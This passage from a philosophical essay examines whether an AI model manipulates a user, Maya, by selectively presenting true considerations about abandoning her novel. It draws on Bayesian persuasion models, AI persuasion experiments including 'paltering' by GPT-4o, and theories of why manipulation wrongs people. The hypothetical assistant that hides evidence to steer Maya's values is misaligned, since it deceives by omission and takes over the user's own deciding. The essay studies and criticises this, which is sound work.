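The defender can add that every argument is selective. There is no neutral list of everything relevant to how a person should live, and Cohen's example of the doctor shows that trying to say everything can make matters worse. Essayists and friends both argue for one side. When a friend says "Take the job, you'd love it" and gives three reasons, we don't call the friend a manipulator for not mentioning the commute.

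One-sided arguments might also be defended on grounds of respect. Galley holds that offering people reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. In one of his cases, a professor meets a pregnant waitress who rejects vaccines, and says nothing because he thinks she can't weigh the evidence. Galley argues that this silence is paternalistic. A rule that protected Maya from one-sided arguments might be insulting in the same way, because it would assume that she can't think of the other side herself.

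This is a good defence of one-sided argument in general, but a much weaker defence of this assistant. True additions to Maya's evidence can still mislead her if she takes them for a fair sample, though how much depends on how she thinks they were selected. We excuse the friend partly because friends who sound enthusiastic do not pretend to have weighed everything. Galley's argument from respect can also be used against the assistant, which kept quiet about the editor because it did not trust Maya to weigh the request properly. It could have mentioned the request and argued that the request mattered less than she thought, which would have been persuasion in Galley's sense.

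### Selecting and suppressing

The defender is right that an adviser has to select what to say. Breakey distinguishes selection from suppression mainly by the reason for the omission. A speaker with little time may cover only the strongest points for a thesis, and may put some evidence first or frame the argument around it, without engaging in rational manipulation. Breakey objects to leaving something out because the listener might be persuaded by it.

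The reversal described earlier gives a rough way to apply this to Maya. If the assistant has room for only three points, the editor's interest might fairly rank fourth and be left out. But if the assistant would have put a fresh rejection from the same editor first, lack of room doesn't explain the omission. This comparison tests only whether the direction of the evidence affected the choice, not how much weight the editor's interest deserves.

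Emphasis is a harder excuse to assess because it can have nearly the same effect as omission. If the assistant wrote several paragraphs on Maya's lost friendships and then half a sentence about the editor, Breakey would count this as rational manipulation only if the assistant kept the half-sentence short to hide the point. He has good reason to be lenient, since Maya can see the point and ask about it, but his definition then excludes much slanted advice.

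When a speaker openly argues for one side, listeners adjust what they expect to hear. Jurors know that rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that a salesperson is there to sell. Someone in a quarrel has little reason to expect help from the other side, and nobody expects a scientist to volunteer pseudoscience. In each case the listener can discount what they hear or look for information elsewhere. The assistant that openly presses Maya therefore does not rationally manipulate her, though wearing her down may be wrong for other reasons.

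Breakey requires that the listener have a "compelling" reason to expect omissions, because roles are often ambiguous. A doctor may recommend a treatment as an advocate would, while still owing the patient the information needed for consent. A general-purpose assistant's role is at least as ambiguous, and its style can suggest impartiality. McKenna discusses an "objective style" that sets out facts and reasons plainly, without spin, and argues that using it to present a highly selective set of facts is manipulative. Many assistants write in something like this style by default.

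A speaker may be excused for leaving out something the listener already knows, but only if the speaker has good reason to think she knows it and will take it into account. If Maya mentioned the editor once in March and asks for advice in September after a bad week, the assistant may not have good reason to think she will take the editor into account. An author writing for the public has a better excuse, since no book can address every reader's concerns, whereas an assistant with a record of its conversations with Maya is writing only for her and may find her concerns in that record.

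Lack of space stops being an excuse for omissions as a conversation grows longer. Suppose that seven considerations matter to Maya's decision and each reply has room for three. One reply must leave out four, but three replies could cover all seven. Breakey says that in lengthy discussions and repeated messages, at some point the speaker has had the opportunity to address the contrary evidence. If Maya has asked about the novel on twenty evenings and the assistant has never mentioned how happy she is when she writes, lack of space can't explain the omission.

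## How far can selected true evidence move a careful listener?

If an assistant never mentions how happy Maya is on writing days, the omission may change her mind a great deal or hardly at all. The effect depends on how much weight the missing evidence deserves and whether Maya allows for how the assistant chooses what to tell her. We can use probability theory to calculate the effect on an ideal listener who weighs all evidence correctly, and experiments show how real people respond.

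### Updating by odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1, and 75 per cent is 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true raises even odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. Equally strong evidence against the claim divides the odds by 1.5.

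Suppose Maya gives even odds to the claim "a quieter life would suit me better". The assistant knows ten true and independent considerations. Five support the claim and each multiplies its odds by 1.5, while the other five count against it and each divides the odds by 1.5.

| What Maya hears and knows | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten considerations | 1.5⁵ ÷ 1.5⁵ = 1 | 50% |
| The five favourable ones, which she takes for a fair sample | 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 | 88% |
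| The same five, knowing that ten exist and that the assistant shows only favourable ones | 1.5⁵ ÷ 1.5⁵ = 1 | 50% |
| The same five, knowing that the assistant shows only favourable ones but not whether five or ten exist | about 1.3 | 57% |

In the second row, Maya hears nothing false and gives each point its proper weight, but she is wrong about how the assistant chose the points. In the third row, she corrects completely for the assistant's selection, because she can infer that the five missing considerations all favour the novel.

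The last row assumes that she starts out thinking five and ten equally likely. If the assistant knew only five considerations, all five would favour the quieter life about 4 per cent of the time. If it knew ten, exactly five would favour it about 20 per cent of the time. Ten is therefore much more likely, and her answer ends up at 57 per cent, closer to 50 than to 88. That is the best she can do with what she knows, but full information would take her to either 50 or 88 per cent. Her suspicion also leads her to give too little weight to what an honest assistant tells her if it knew only five considerations and mentioned them all. It would help if the assistant said, "I know of ten considerations, and these are the five in favour of stopping."

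### When a sceptical listener forces disclosure

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied how far a listener's suspicion can protect them. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer orders more. He can withhold data or describe it vaguely, but he cannot misreport it. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the decision.

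A salesman with excellent results will show them. A buyer will then take silence as a sign that the results are less than excellent, so a salesman with good results does better to show his too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower level of results, down to the worst. Milgrom's proof is more direct. The salesman could always tell the buyer everything, so any other report he chooses must impress the buyer at least as much. But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy will not overestimate the results on average, so the report must impress the buyer exactly as much as full disclosure would.

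The result holds only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom mentioned but did not explore the case where nobody can check how many pieces of data the salesman has. Maya can't check this about the assistant either. Its silence might mean that it is withholding something in favour of the novel or that it has nothing to add, so she can't treat every silence as bad news.

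Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose Maya knows that there are ten considerations, and the assistant has room for only three and picks three that favour the quieter life. If she took them for a fair sample, her confidence that the quieter life suits her would rise to 77 per cent. But ten considerations would include at least three favourable ones 99 per cent of the time if the quieter life suited her, and 83 per cent of the time even if it didn't. Her confidence should therefore rise only to about 54 per cent. Favourable points are weaker evidence when the speaker had more to choose from, and an AI assistant usually has more than a friend does.

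### The prosecutor and the rational judge

A speaker can gain from selecting evidence even when the listener knows how it was selected and corrects for it perfectly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, and she convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result.

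The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

| Result, per 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicated | 30 | 30 | Convicts all 60 |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | Acquits all 40 |

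Half of the implicated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The evidence has not changed her average belief. She thinks guilt 50 per cent likely in 60 cases and impossible in 40, which averages to the 30 per cent she started with. Evidence cannot change the average belief of any rational listener who knows how the speaker produces it. The prosecutor succeeds by raising her belief in guilt just enough for her to convict, in as many cases as possible. In exchange, he makes her certain of innocence in the other cases, but he loses no convictions because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating with such a judge would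 win him more convictions.

An assistant could do something similar by choosing its questions. Suppose a quieter life would suit 30 per cent of the novelists who ask for advice. The assistant could ask questions that bring out a reason to stop writing from all of that 30 per cent and from three in seven of the others. It might ask, "How do you feel on a Sunday night when you haven't written anything?" The answers would be true and in the novelists' own words, and 60 per cent of all the novelists might give up their books.

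### Does the prosecutor manipulate the judge?

Kamenica and Gentzkow casually describe this kind of influence as "manipulating" the listener's action, but it would not count as manipulation on most of the philosophical accounts. The prosecutor does not bypass or worsen the judge's reasoning, which is faultless. She knows both his aim and his method, so nothing is hidden. He exploits no weakness, unless depending on someone else for evidence is a weakness. On Noggle's account, he manipulates her only if he is trying to give her a belief that he considers faulty. The probability of guilt she assigns to each of 30 innocent defendants does rise from 30 to 50 per cent, but he doesn't know which defendants they are, and 50 per cent is the right figure on the evidence they both have. He doesn't meet Breakey's conditions either, because he suppresses nothing.

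Klenk's account implies the opposite. The prosecutor chose this investigation because it produces convictions, and he passed over one that would have revealed more. Gorin's later view also counts against him, because his efforts to convict do not depend on whether there is good reason to convict.

The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. So by her own standard, the prosecutor has neither harmed nor helped her. He harms the 30 innocent defendants he could have cleared. His main fault therefore seems to be misusing his control over the evidence, whether or not we also say that he manipulated the judge.

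The novelists are both judge and defendant, since they make the decision and live with the result. Out of 100, 30 give up a book they should have finished, and another 30 rightly give up a book they would otherwise have continued. If wrongly giving up a book is as bad as wrongly continuing one, the novelists are on average no worse off than if they had never asked. But an adviser's job is to ask better questions, which would have distinguished the two groups.

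### Where the model does not fit

Considerations about how to live are rarely independent. "You have lost touch with friends" and "the novel takes up your weekends" describe much the same problem. If all five favourable points were versions of one fact, together they should take Maya to 60 per cent, not 88. An assistant can therefore mislead her by presenting one reason as five, even if it leaves nothing out.

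There is also no fixed number of considerations about a person's life, so Maya can't work out how many are missing. The considerations have no agreed weights either, because theories of well-being differ on how much happiness matters.

The model's most important limit is that evidence can change what Maya believes but not what she values. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out any influence on how much the listener gains or loses from each outcome. Suppose the prosecutor could make the judge care less about convicting innocent people, so that she convicted anyone who was at least 30 per cent likely to be guilty. She would then convict every defendant without any investigation. Similarly, if an assistant persuaded Maya that abandoning a good novel is only a small loss, she would stop even if she still thought the novel was quite likely the better choice. Knowing how the assistant selects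 evidence would not protect her against this.

### Experiments on persuasion with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model. They rated their agreement with a position on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or giving facts and evidence.

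Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a single one of Maya's ten considerations would produce a similar rise, from 50 to about 60 per cent. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

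Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim, whether or not it was true, was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. They rated 81 per cent of the 466,769 claims they checked as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, and the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

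Later studies also emphasise information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that the number of checkable claims accounts for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders and helps explain why some of the humans were more persuasive than others.

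These are correlations, and messages with more claims may differ in other ways. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the role of facts more directly by removing one feature at a time from conversations in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
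| The AI had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The short replies contained about a third fewer claims than usual and worked at least as well, so relevance may matter more than quantity. However, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points.

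### Do people allow for a one-sided source?

Maya can correct for one-sided evidence only if she knows it is one-sided. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such a disclosure made a chatbot whose claims were 95.7 per cent accurate less persuasive. The two results are compatible if the reduction was too small for the first study to detect.

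*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 people in which an AI corrected a misconception. On a scale of 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among participants who received no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who had received the stronger of two messages about political bias in the AI. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), labelling products as sponsored and telling people that the AI would promote some of them lowered the share who chose a sponsored product by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

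These warnings gave people roughly the information Maya has in the last row of the odds table. They knew which side the source favored but not how much it was leaving out, so a partial correction was reasonable. When the AI was arguing against something false, ignoring it completely would have left people with less accurate beliefs.

### Evidence that is true but selected

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing selective truth. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. When allowed to lie, the model raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

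Part of this drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. But belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of all conversations with this instruction that had the most accurate claims. The researchers suggest that the model was "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression.

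This is good evidence that mostly true content can lead people towards a false conclusion, but it is not a pure test, since 5.9 per cent of the claims made for the theories were still false. The results may also overstate how well honesty would protect Maya. About nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, so a model limited to the truth could offer little support for them. Maya's case has five good points on each side, so an assistant limited to the truth could argue strongly for either.

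*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) kept the facts the same and varied the model's goal. The researchers gave 12 model configurations 160 decisions, such as whether a family should choose an insurance plan, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The models hardly ever left facts out. Neutral summaries included 99.6 per cent of the unfavourable facts, and summaries with a goal 98.5 per cent.

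The goal mainly affected order and wording. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". Two annotators compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries for 50 of the decisions. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56 per cent of the time where the measured distortion was greatest, and 14 per cent of the time where it was smallest. Giannouris and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries changed readers' beliefs or choices. They also supplied a list of six facts to summarise, so an omission would have been easy to notice. Maya's assistant has no such list, and she would find an omission much harder to notice.

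None of these studies compared people who heard every relevant truth with people who heard only one side. An experiment could give one group all ten of Maya's considerations, a second group only the five favourable ones, and a third group the same five with a note that five more exist. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the omission, and the third group would show how well people correct for the omission when they know how much is missing.

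## Is it wrong to manipulate people into a view that is good for them?

Such an experiment would measure how far an omission changes people's minds, but not whether it is wrong to change them that way. The question is hardest when everything turns out well, because it is then not obvious what the person could complain about. Suppose that Maya is happier after the one-sided dialogue and that the quieter life really is better for her. Suppose also that the assistant can have aims, and that it was acting for her own good when it left out the editor's request and how happy she is on days when she writes. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) calls persuasion with such aims benign or paternalistic, but adds that it may still use manipulative means.

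The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that good consequences can justify manipulation with the example of an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed, the interrogator is justified, but he should still use an honest method if one would work. Others hold that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and that in some settings, such as a play that works on the audience's emotions or a feint in a football match, it isn't wrong at all. Marcia Baron combines the two views.

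Maya is not a terrorist or an opponent in a game. If the omission was pro tanto wrong, its benefit to her doesn't excuse the assistant unless honesty would have failed, and the assistant never tried being honest.

### Harm and autonomy

Manipulation often harms people, for example by keeping them in abusive relationships or costing them money. But nearly everyone thinks it can be at least slightly wrong to manipulate people for their own benefit, which couldn't be true if harm were all that was wrong with manipulation. Showing that a nudge benefits people therefore does not settle whether it wrongs them.

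An account based on harm can still explain an objection to risk. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) objects to manipulation partly on welfare grounds, because manipulators override the choices of the people whose lives are at stake and usually know less about those lives. Maya can object that the assistant risked her future even though things turned out well, just as a passenger can object to a drunk driver who got her home safely. But this objection weakens as the assistant's judgements become more accurate. After months of conversation, it may have information about her moods that she has forgotten, and if it were almost never wrong, there would be little risk.

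Many philosophers say instead that manipulation damages autonomy. Yet some manipulation seems to support autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away, which helps her keep to her own decision. A defender of the autonomy explanation can say that Irving does nothing wrong, or that he damages Tonya's autonomy briefly but strengthens it overall. Irving's defence doesn't apply to the one-sided assistant, because Maya was still asking whether to give up the novel.

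Sarah Buss (2005) doubts that autonomy has much to do with whether manipulation is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has two objections. First, manipulators do not take away their targets' choices, and usually rely on them to choose. Second, autonomous people would have no reason to reject manipulation in general, because it is "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting show their best side and time their attention carefully, and few of those they court would prefer a balanced account of them.

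One reply to Buss's point about choice is that people who choose based on false information are less able to reach the ends they have set themselves. This explains why it is wrong to send a traveller to Minsk when he wants to go to Pinsk. It explains Maya's case less well, because the conversation changed her ends and, by assumption, improved her life. To cover her case, the defender has to add that people also need accurate information to decide what their ends should be.

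One reply to the point about love is that manipulation isn't wrong when autonomous people would accept it. This seems right. People can enjoy artifice in courtship without defeating its purpose, but someone who asks for advice wants to know what is relevant to their decision. Agreeing in advance that the adviser may hide some of it would largely defeat the purpose of asking.

Greenspan considers a related condition, that manipulation is justified only when the target would endorse the process as well as the result. If a friend uses a trick to cheer up a depressed person, that person might endorse both. In some cases it may be enough that the target can laugh off the manipulation. Maya might laugh off the missing editor too, but only if she judges it by values that the method helped to give her.

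### Using someone for her own good

Claudia Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". On this explanation, which draws on Kant, manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a device to operate. But people usually object to being used because somebody else benefits, and here Maya is the one who benefits.

Renzo argues that if I manipulate you so that you achieve something you want, I make your happiness my aim, but I don't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes. His objection applies even more strongly to Maya, because the person he imagines already has the goal, whereas the assistant also chose Maya's goal.

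The one-sided assistant withholds what Maya would need to know in order to disagree. This answers the objection that every adviser with an opinion hopes the listener will come to share it, because the assistant in the balanced dialogue also leans towards stopping but gives her that information. On Renzo's explanation, Maya therefore has a complaint against the one-sided assistant that does not depend on how her life turns out.

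### Bad because mistakes are bad

Noggle's 2025 book offers a simpler explanation. If manipulation works by introducing mistakes, it is bad because mistakes are bad. Maya made a mistake when she took a partial list of reasons for a complete one.

But Maya has little to regret, much like a walker who misreads a map and finds a better path. Noggle could say that a mistake in reasoning is bad in itself, whatever it leads to, but that gives her only a small complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the badness of a mistake can explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation. Maya could have made the same mistake with nobody to blame, so her complaint against the assistant must be about more than the mistake.

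### Gibert: some other right

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. She denies that damage to a person's reasoning explains the wrong, and gives examples of manipulation that worsens reasoning but seems innocent. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A lawyer picks an expert witness whom the jury will find charming. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking bad shots.

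Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that people dispute whether such tactics are acceptable, and that even if they are, the conventions of a competition may excuse what would otherwise be wrong. Gibert also gives the example of a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and observes that nobody owes the man an apology. Parmer points out that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is normally wrong.

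In another case close to the one-sided dialogue, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. On Gibert's account, this is wrong because it violates a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this explanation ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and any theory would have to forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation.

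Gibert's view fits Maya's case better than Tom's. We already think that doctors and financial advisers owe their clients the relevant facts, and we can defend this duty without mentioning manipulation. If the assistant has taken on an adviser's role, Maya has a right of the kind Gibert needs, and the assistant infringed it however well things went. But a general-purpose assistant's role is seldom clear, so it is often hard to say whether it has taken on an adviser's role.

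In *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Parry proposes a broader right that would avoid that difficulty. On his account, competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. Benefiting them without adequately consulting their will violates that right. Maya asked only for help with a decision, so on Parry's view, having a better life would not answer her complaint.

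### Cohen: not even typically bad

Cohen rejects an assumption behind most of these explanations, that manipulation needs an excuse. He opens his book with examples from an ordinary morning. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to trick yourself out of bed. You tell your small daughter that dressing faster than you will prove she is grown up. You are late, so you text a sensitive colleague a slightly dramatic account of the delay, and on the stairs you beam at a grouchy landlord. Cohen counts all of these as manipulation, including the trick you play on yourself, and sees nothing much wrong with any of them.

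Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is neither pro tanto wrong nor bad at its core. It is not pro tanto wrong because none of the features that can make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. In Cohen's view, human life would also go worse without manipulation, because it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand each other when reasoning would fail or backfire.

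Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, accepts that manipulating people resembles operating a machine, but denies that it has to show the disrespect of treating them as objects. Play can be respectful without appealing to anyone's reason. Politeness and privacy often depend on manipulation, as when a host steers the conversation away from a guest's divorce.

Cohen offers the best defence of the assistant. Maya has worked on her novel for eight years, so she may hear any argument against it as an insult, and a blunt one might only make her more stubborn. An assistant that first praises her latest draft so that she will listen may help her understand more than one that lists the rejections, which makes the praise hard to regret even if it is manipulation.

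But getting someone to listen is different from controlling what she hears. Cohen's everyday examples mostly ease people towards something they already want or have to do. The daughter must get dressed, and the colleague wants to feel respected. Maya, however, was still working out what she wanted. Cohen can accept this, since he agrees that manipulation is often bad and denies only that it is bad by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who uses "manipulation" as a neutral term must still explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

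### Does a view of one's own good deserve special protection?

Maya's view of her own good will guide her later choices about work, friends, money and whose advice to seek, while a trick that sells her a kettle affects one purchase. Changing that view can therefore do her more harm than the trick, or more good if the new view is better. The possible harm seems a good reason to protect such views especially carefully, but their influence on later choices doesn't by itself show that a beneficial change wrongs her.

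A stronger reason comes from what philosophers call hard choices. *Nudges and hard choices* (Raskoff, 2022) describes someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a philosopher. Medicine pays better and helps people directly, while philosophy offers more freedom. The person prefers each career in some respects and neither overall. This differs from indifference. If the doctor's salary rose by 1 per cent, someone who was exactly indifferent would now choose medicine, but many people would remain torn because they have not settled how much money matters to them compared with freedom.

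Raskoff distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Decisional autonomy is choosing the option one prefers from a decent range. Formative autonomy is settling how to weigh one's values against each other, and so choosing what sort of person to be. Defenders of nudges say that a good nudge helps people get what they already prefer. But in a hard choice people have no such preference, and a nudge may settle the matter for them. Raskoff has little objection to this when the choice is between pancakes and oatmeal, but she does object when it is momentous, meaning that it involves deeply personal and important values.

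Maya probably faces a choice like this if one more friendly email from a publisher would not settle her question. In that case, the assumption that a quieter life is better for her is more questionable. On a desire theory of well-being, there may be no fact about which life is better for her until she has settled what she wants. Only someone with a different theory, such as a hedonist, can say that the assistant was right all along.

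Her later contentment doesn't remove the complaint either. *Abortion Restrictions and Formative Autonomy* (Raskoff, 2024) discusses a Texas law that, from September 2021, banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Clinics reported that some patients had to decide at the same appointment where they learned they were pregnant. One patient said, "I just don't feel like I've had enough time to think about this." Raskoff says these patients had a choice but not the chance to choose for themselves.

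Raskoff thinks choosing for yourself matters even when people can be expected to adapt and be glad of whatever happens, because people sometimes create their preferences by choosing. If choosing only helped them discover what they prefer, it would matter little in such cases. Raskoff's view explains Maya's complaint better than harm or error does, because she might have been content with either life, and the assistant took away her part in deciding which one to live.

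Parents, friends and novels all shape everyone's values, and a rule against influencing values would forbid most of education. Raskoff's idea is more limited than such a rule. The balanced assistant influences Maya's values by giving her more to weigh, while the one-sided assistant removes considerations that weighed on the other side.

The table applies three of these explanations to all six dialogues, supposing each time that the quieter life is better for Maya.

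| Dialogue | Renzo: does someone impose an end through her reasoning? | Gibert: does it infringe another right? | Raskoff: does it settle her values for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | No | No |
| One-sided | Yes | Yes, if an adviser owes her the relevant facts | Yes, if the missing facts kept her torn |
| Ill-timed | Only if it chose the night for its effect | Not clearly | Perhaps, if she never reopens the question |
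| Openly pressing | Probably | Perhaps a right to be left alone | Yes, she gives in before settling them |
| Undisclosed purpose | Yes | Yes, if she has a right to know her adviser's interests | Only if the steering did the weighing |
| Unplanned drift | No | Only if someone can infringe it unintentionally | Yes, gradually |

### If every answer pushes somewhere

The assistant's developers might reply that neutrality is impossible. Any answer has to mention either achievement or friendship first, and describe the novel as a calling, a project or a hobby. Even "only you can decide" may sound to a tired person like permission to stop. The developers might conclude that if every answer influences Maya, the assistant may as well steer her towards the better life.

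The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. As the example of the crowded subway train showed, a deliberate shove is not justified just because some bumping is inevitable. This omission was also avoidable, since mentioning the editor would have taken only one sentence.

The argument does show that we can't reasonably demand an assistant with no influence. A more sensible demand is that the assistant not use its unavoidable influence to steer people toward a particular conclusion. It could ask Maya what matters to her before offering its own list, vary the order in which it presents the two lives, and say which way it leans.

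This gets harder once developers know how the order of an AI's points affects people. Suppose they discover that mentioning friendship first makes people more likely to abandon ambitious projects. Keeping that order, which had been an accident, then becomes a decision, and they need a reason for it other than liking the result.

### When silence is worse

Baron describes manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices. The other is failing to offer helpful advice, or to stop someone from doing something very dangerous, such as driving home drunk. Someone who avoids manipulating people by saying nothing about how they live could fall into this second vice.

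Suppose Maya's view of her good is plainly harming her. She thinks her life is worthless unless a publisher takes the book, and she has stopped sleeping and seeing anyone. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) discusses users who blame their distress on lacking something external and expect getting it to cure them. An assistant that goes along with them abandons a duty of care, while one that overrides them undermines their autonomy and loses their trust. The paper argues that existing approaches to alignment treat this as a choice between safety and autonomy and specify little in between.

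Good friends often influence each other without manipulation. One might say, "I'm worried about you. You used to love writing, and now you only talk about publishers." A therapist might ask Maya what she thinks publication would change. Both are trying to influence her view of her own good, and neither hides anything. For an assistant, this kind of open influence is the most useful alternative to manipulation, and more useful than silence.

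If Maya's life were in danger and open concern had failed, a friend who tricked her into seeing a doctor might do a pro tanto wrong and still act rightly. The same trick would be much harder to justify if she were merely living less well than she could, because she would have time to hear the arguments and change her own mind.

The assistant also has to be right that her view is harming her. Sarah Skwire criticised two economists, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, for seeing manipulation wherever consumers made choices the economists thought foolish. She thought this showed contempt for poorer people's decisions. An assistant could similarly assume that a woman is harming herself by spending her weekends on an unpublished novel, only because the choice seems foolish. Unlike sleeplessness or despair, an unusual ambition is not bad on every theory of well-being.

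### One adviser for millions

A friend who talks Maya out of her novel affects one life, but an assistant with the same habit may have that conversation with a million novelists. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, cite the scale of people's contact with algorithms as one reason for special concern about online manipulation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the possible harms of AI manipulation range from exploiting individuals to eroding trust in general.

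A good outcome for one person excuses less when an assistant treats many people the same way. Suppose the assistant persuades a million novelists to stop writing, and a quieter life would suit 600,000 of them but not the other 400,000. Maya is among the 600,000, but the assistant treated her no differently from the rest. It can defend the result in her case by saying that she is better off, but its developers have to defend its habit of persuading all such novelists to stop.

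The habit might even do well on average. If the million novelists had each asked a friend who pushed them one way or the other at random, only about half would have ended up in the life that suited them. Shen and colleagues observe that influence can be good for a population and still paternalistic towards the individual, and the reverse. But the friends would have left about 500,000 people writing, and someone who had wrongly given up could have met one of them, seen what that life was like and thought again. If everyone follows the assistant, nobody will still be writing for that person to meet.

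An assistant that manipulates Maya wrongs her more if it also talks to a million other people, because the wrong becomes harder to correct. She has less reason to doubt her new view of life, and so is less likely to discover any mistake in it. A friend she asks for a second opinion may have consulted the same assistant, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation even though both opinions come from one source. Her complaint does not grow simply because strangers share it. If the assistant took away her part in deciding what to value, it would have done so even if it had spoken to her alone.

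## Do AI systems do this, and can it be measured?

Measuring how many people an assistant manipulates requires deciding which conversations count as manipulation. The accounts disagree about most of the six dialogues, so researchers who use different accounts can report very different totals from the same transcripts.

### Measuring without an agreed definition

Felicia Ackerman's *The Concept of Manipulativeness* (1995) and Cohen (2025) treat manipulation as a cluster of features. On such a view, secrecy, pressure, deceit and exploiting a weakness can all make conduct more manipulative, but no single feature appears in every case.

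Anne Barnhill (2022) and Sunstein (2025) more practically recommend naming the specific feature that is troubling. For example, a regulator can establish that a company hid a fee without first defining manipulation.

The cluster view suggests adding up researchers' ratings of each feature, while the practical advice suggests testing for each feature separately. Suppose researchers rate conversations from 0 to 10 on several features. The one-sided assistant gets 9 for leaving out evidence and 0 for everything else. Another assistant is slightly flattering, vague, dramatic and pushy, and gets 3 for each. The second assistant has the higher total, 12 against 9, although Maya probably has more reason to complain about the first. Separate tests would show the 9 clearly but could miss several mild tactics that work together.

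### Google DeepMind's evaluation

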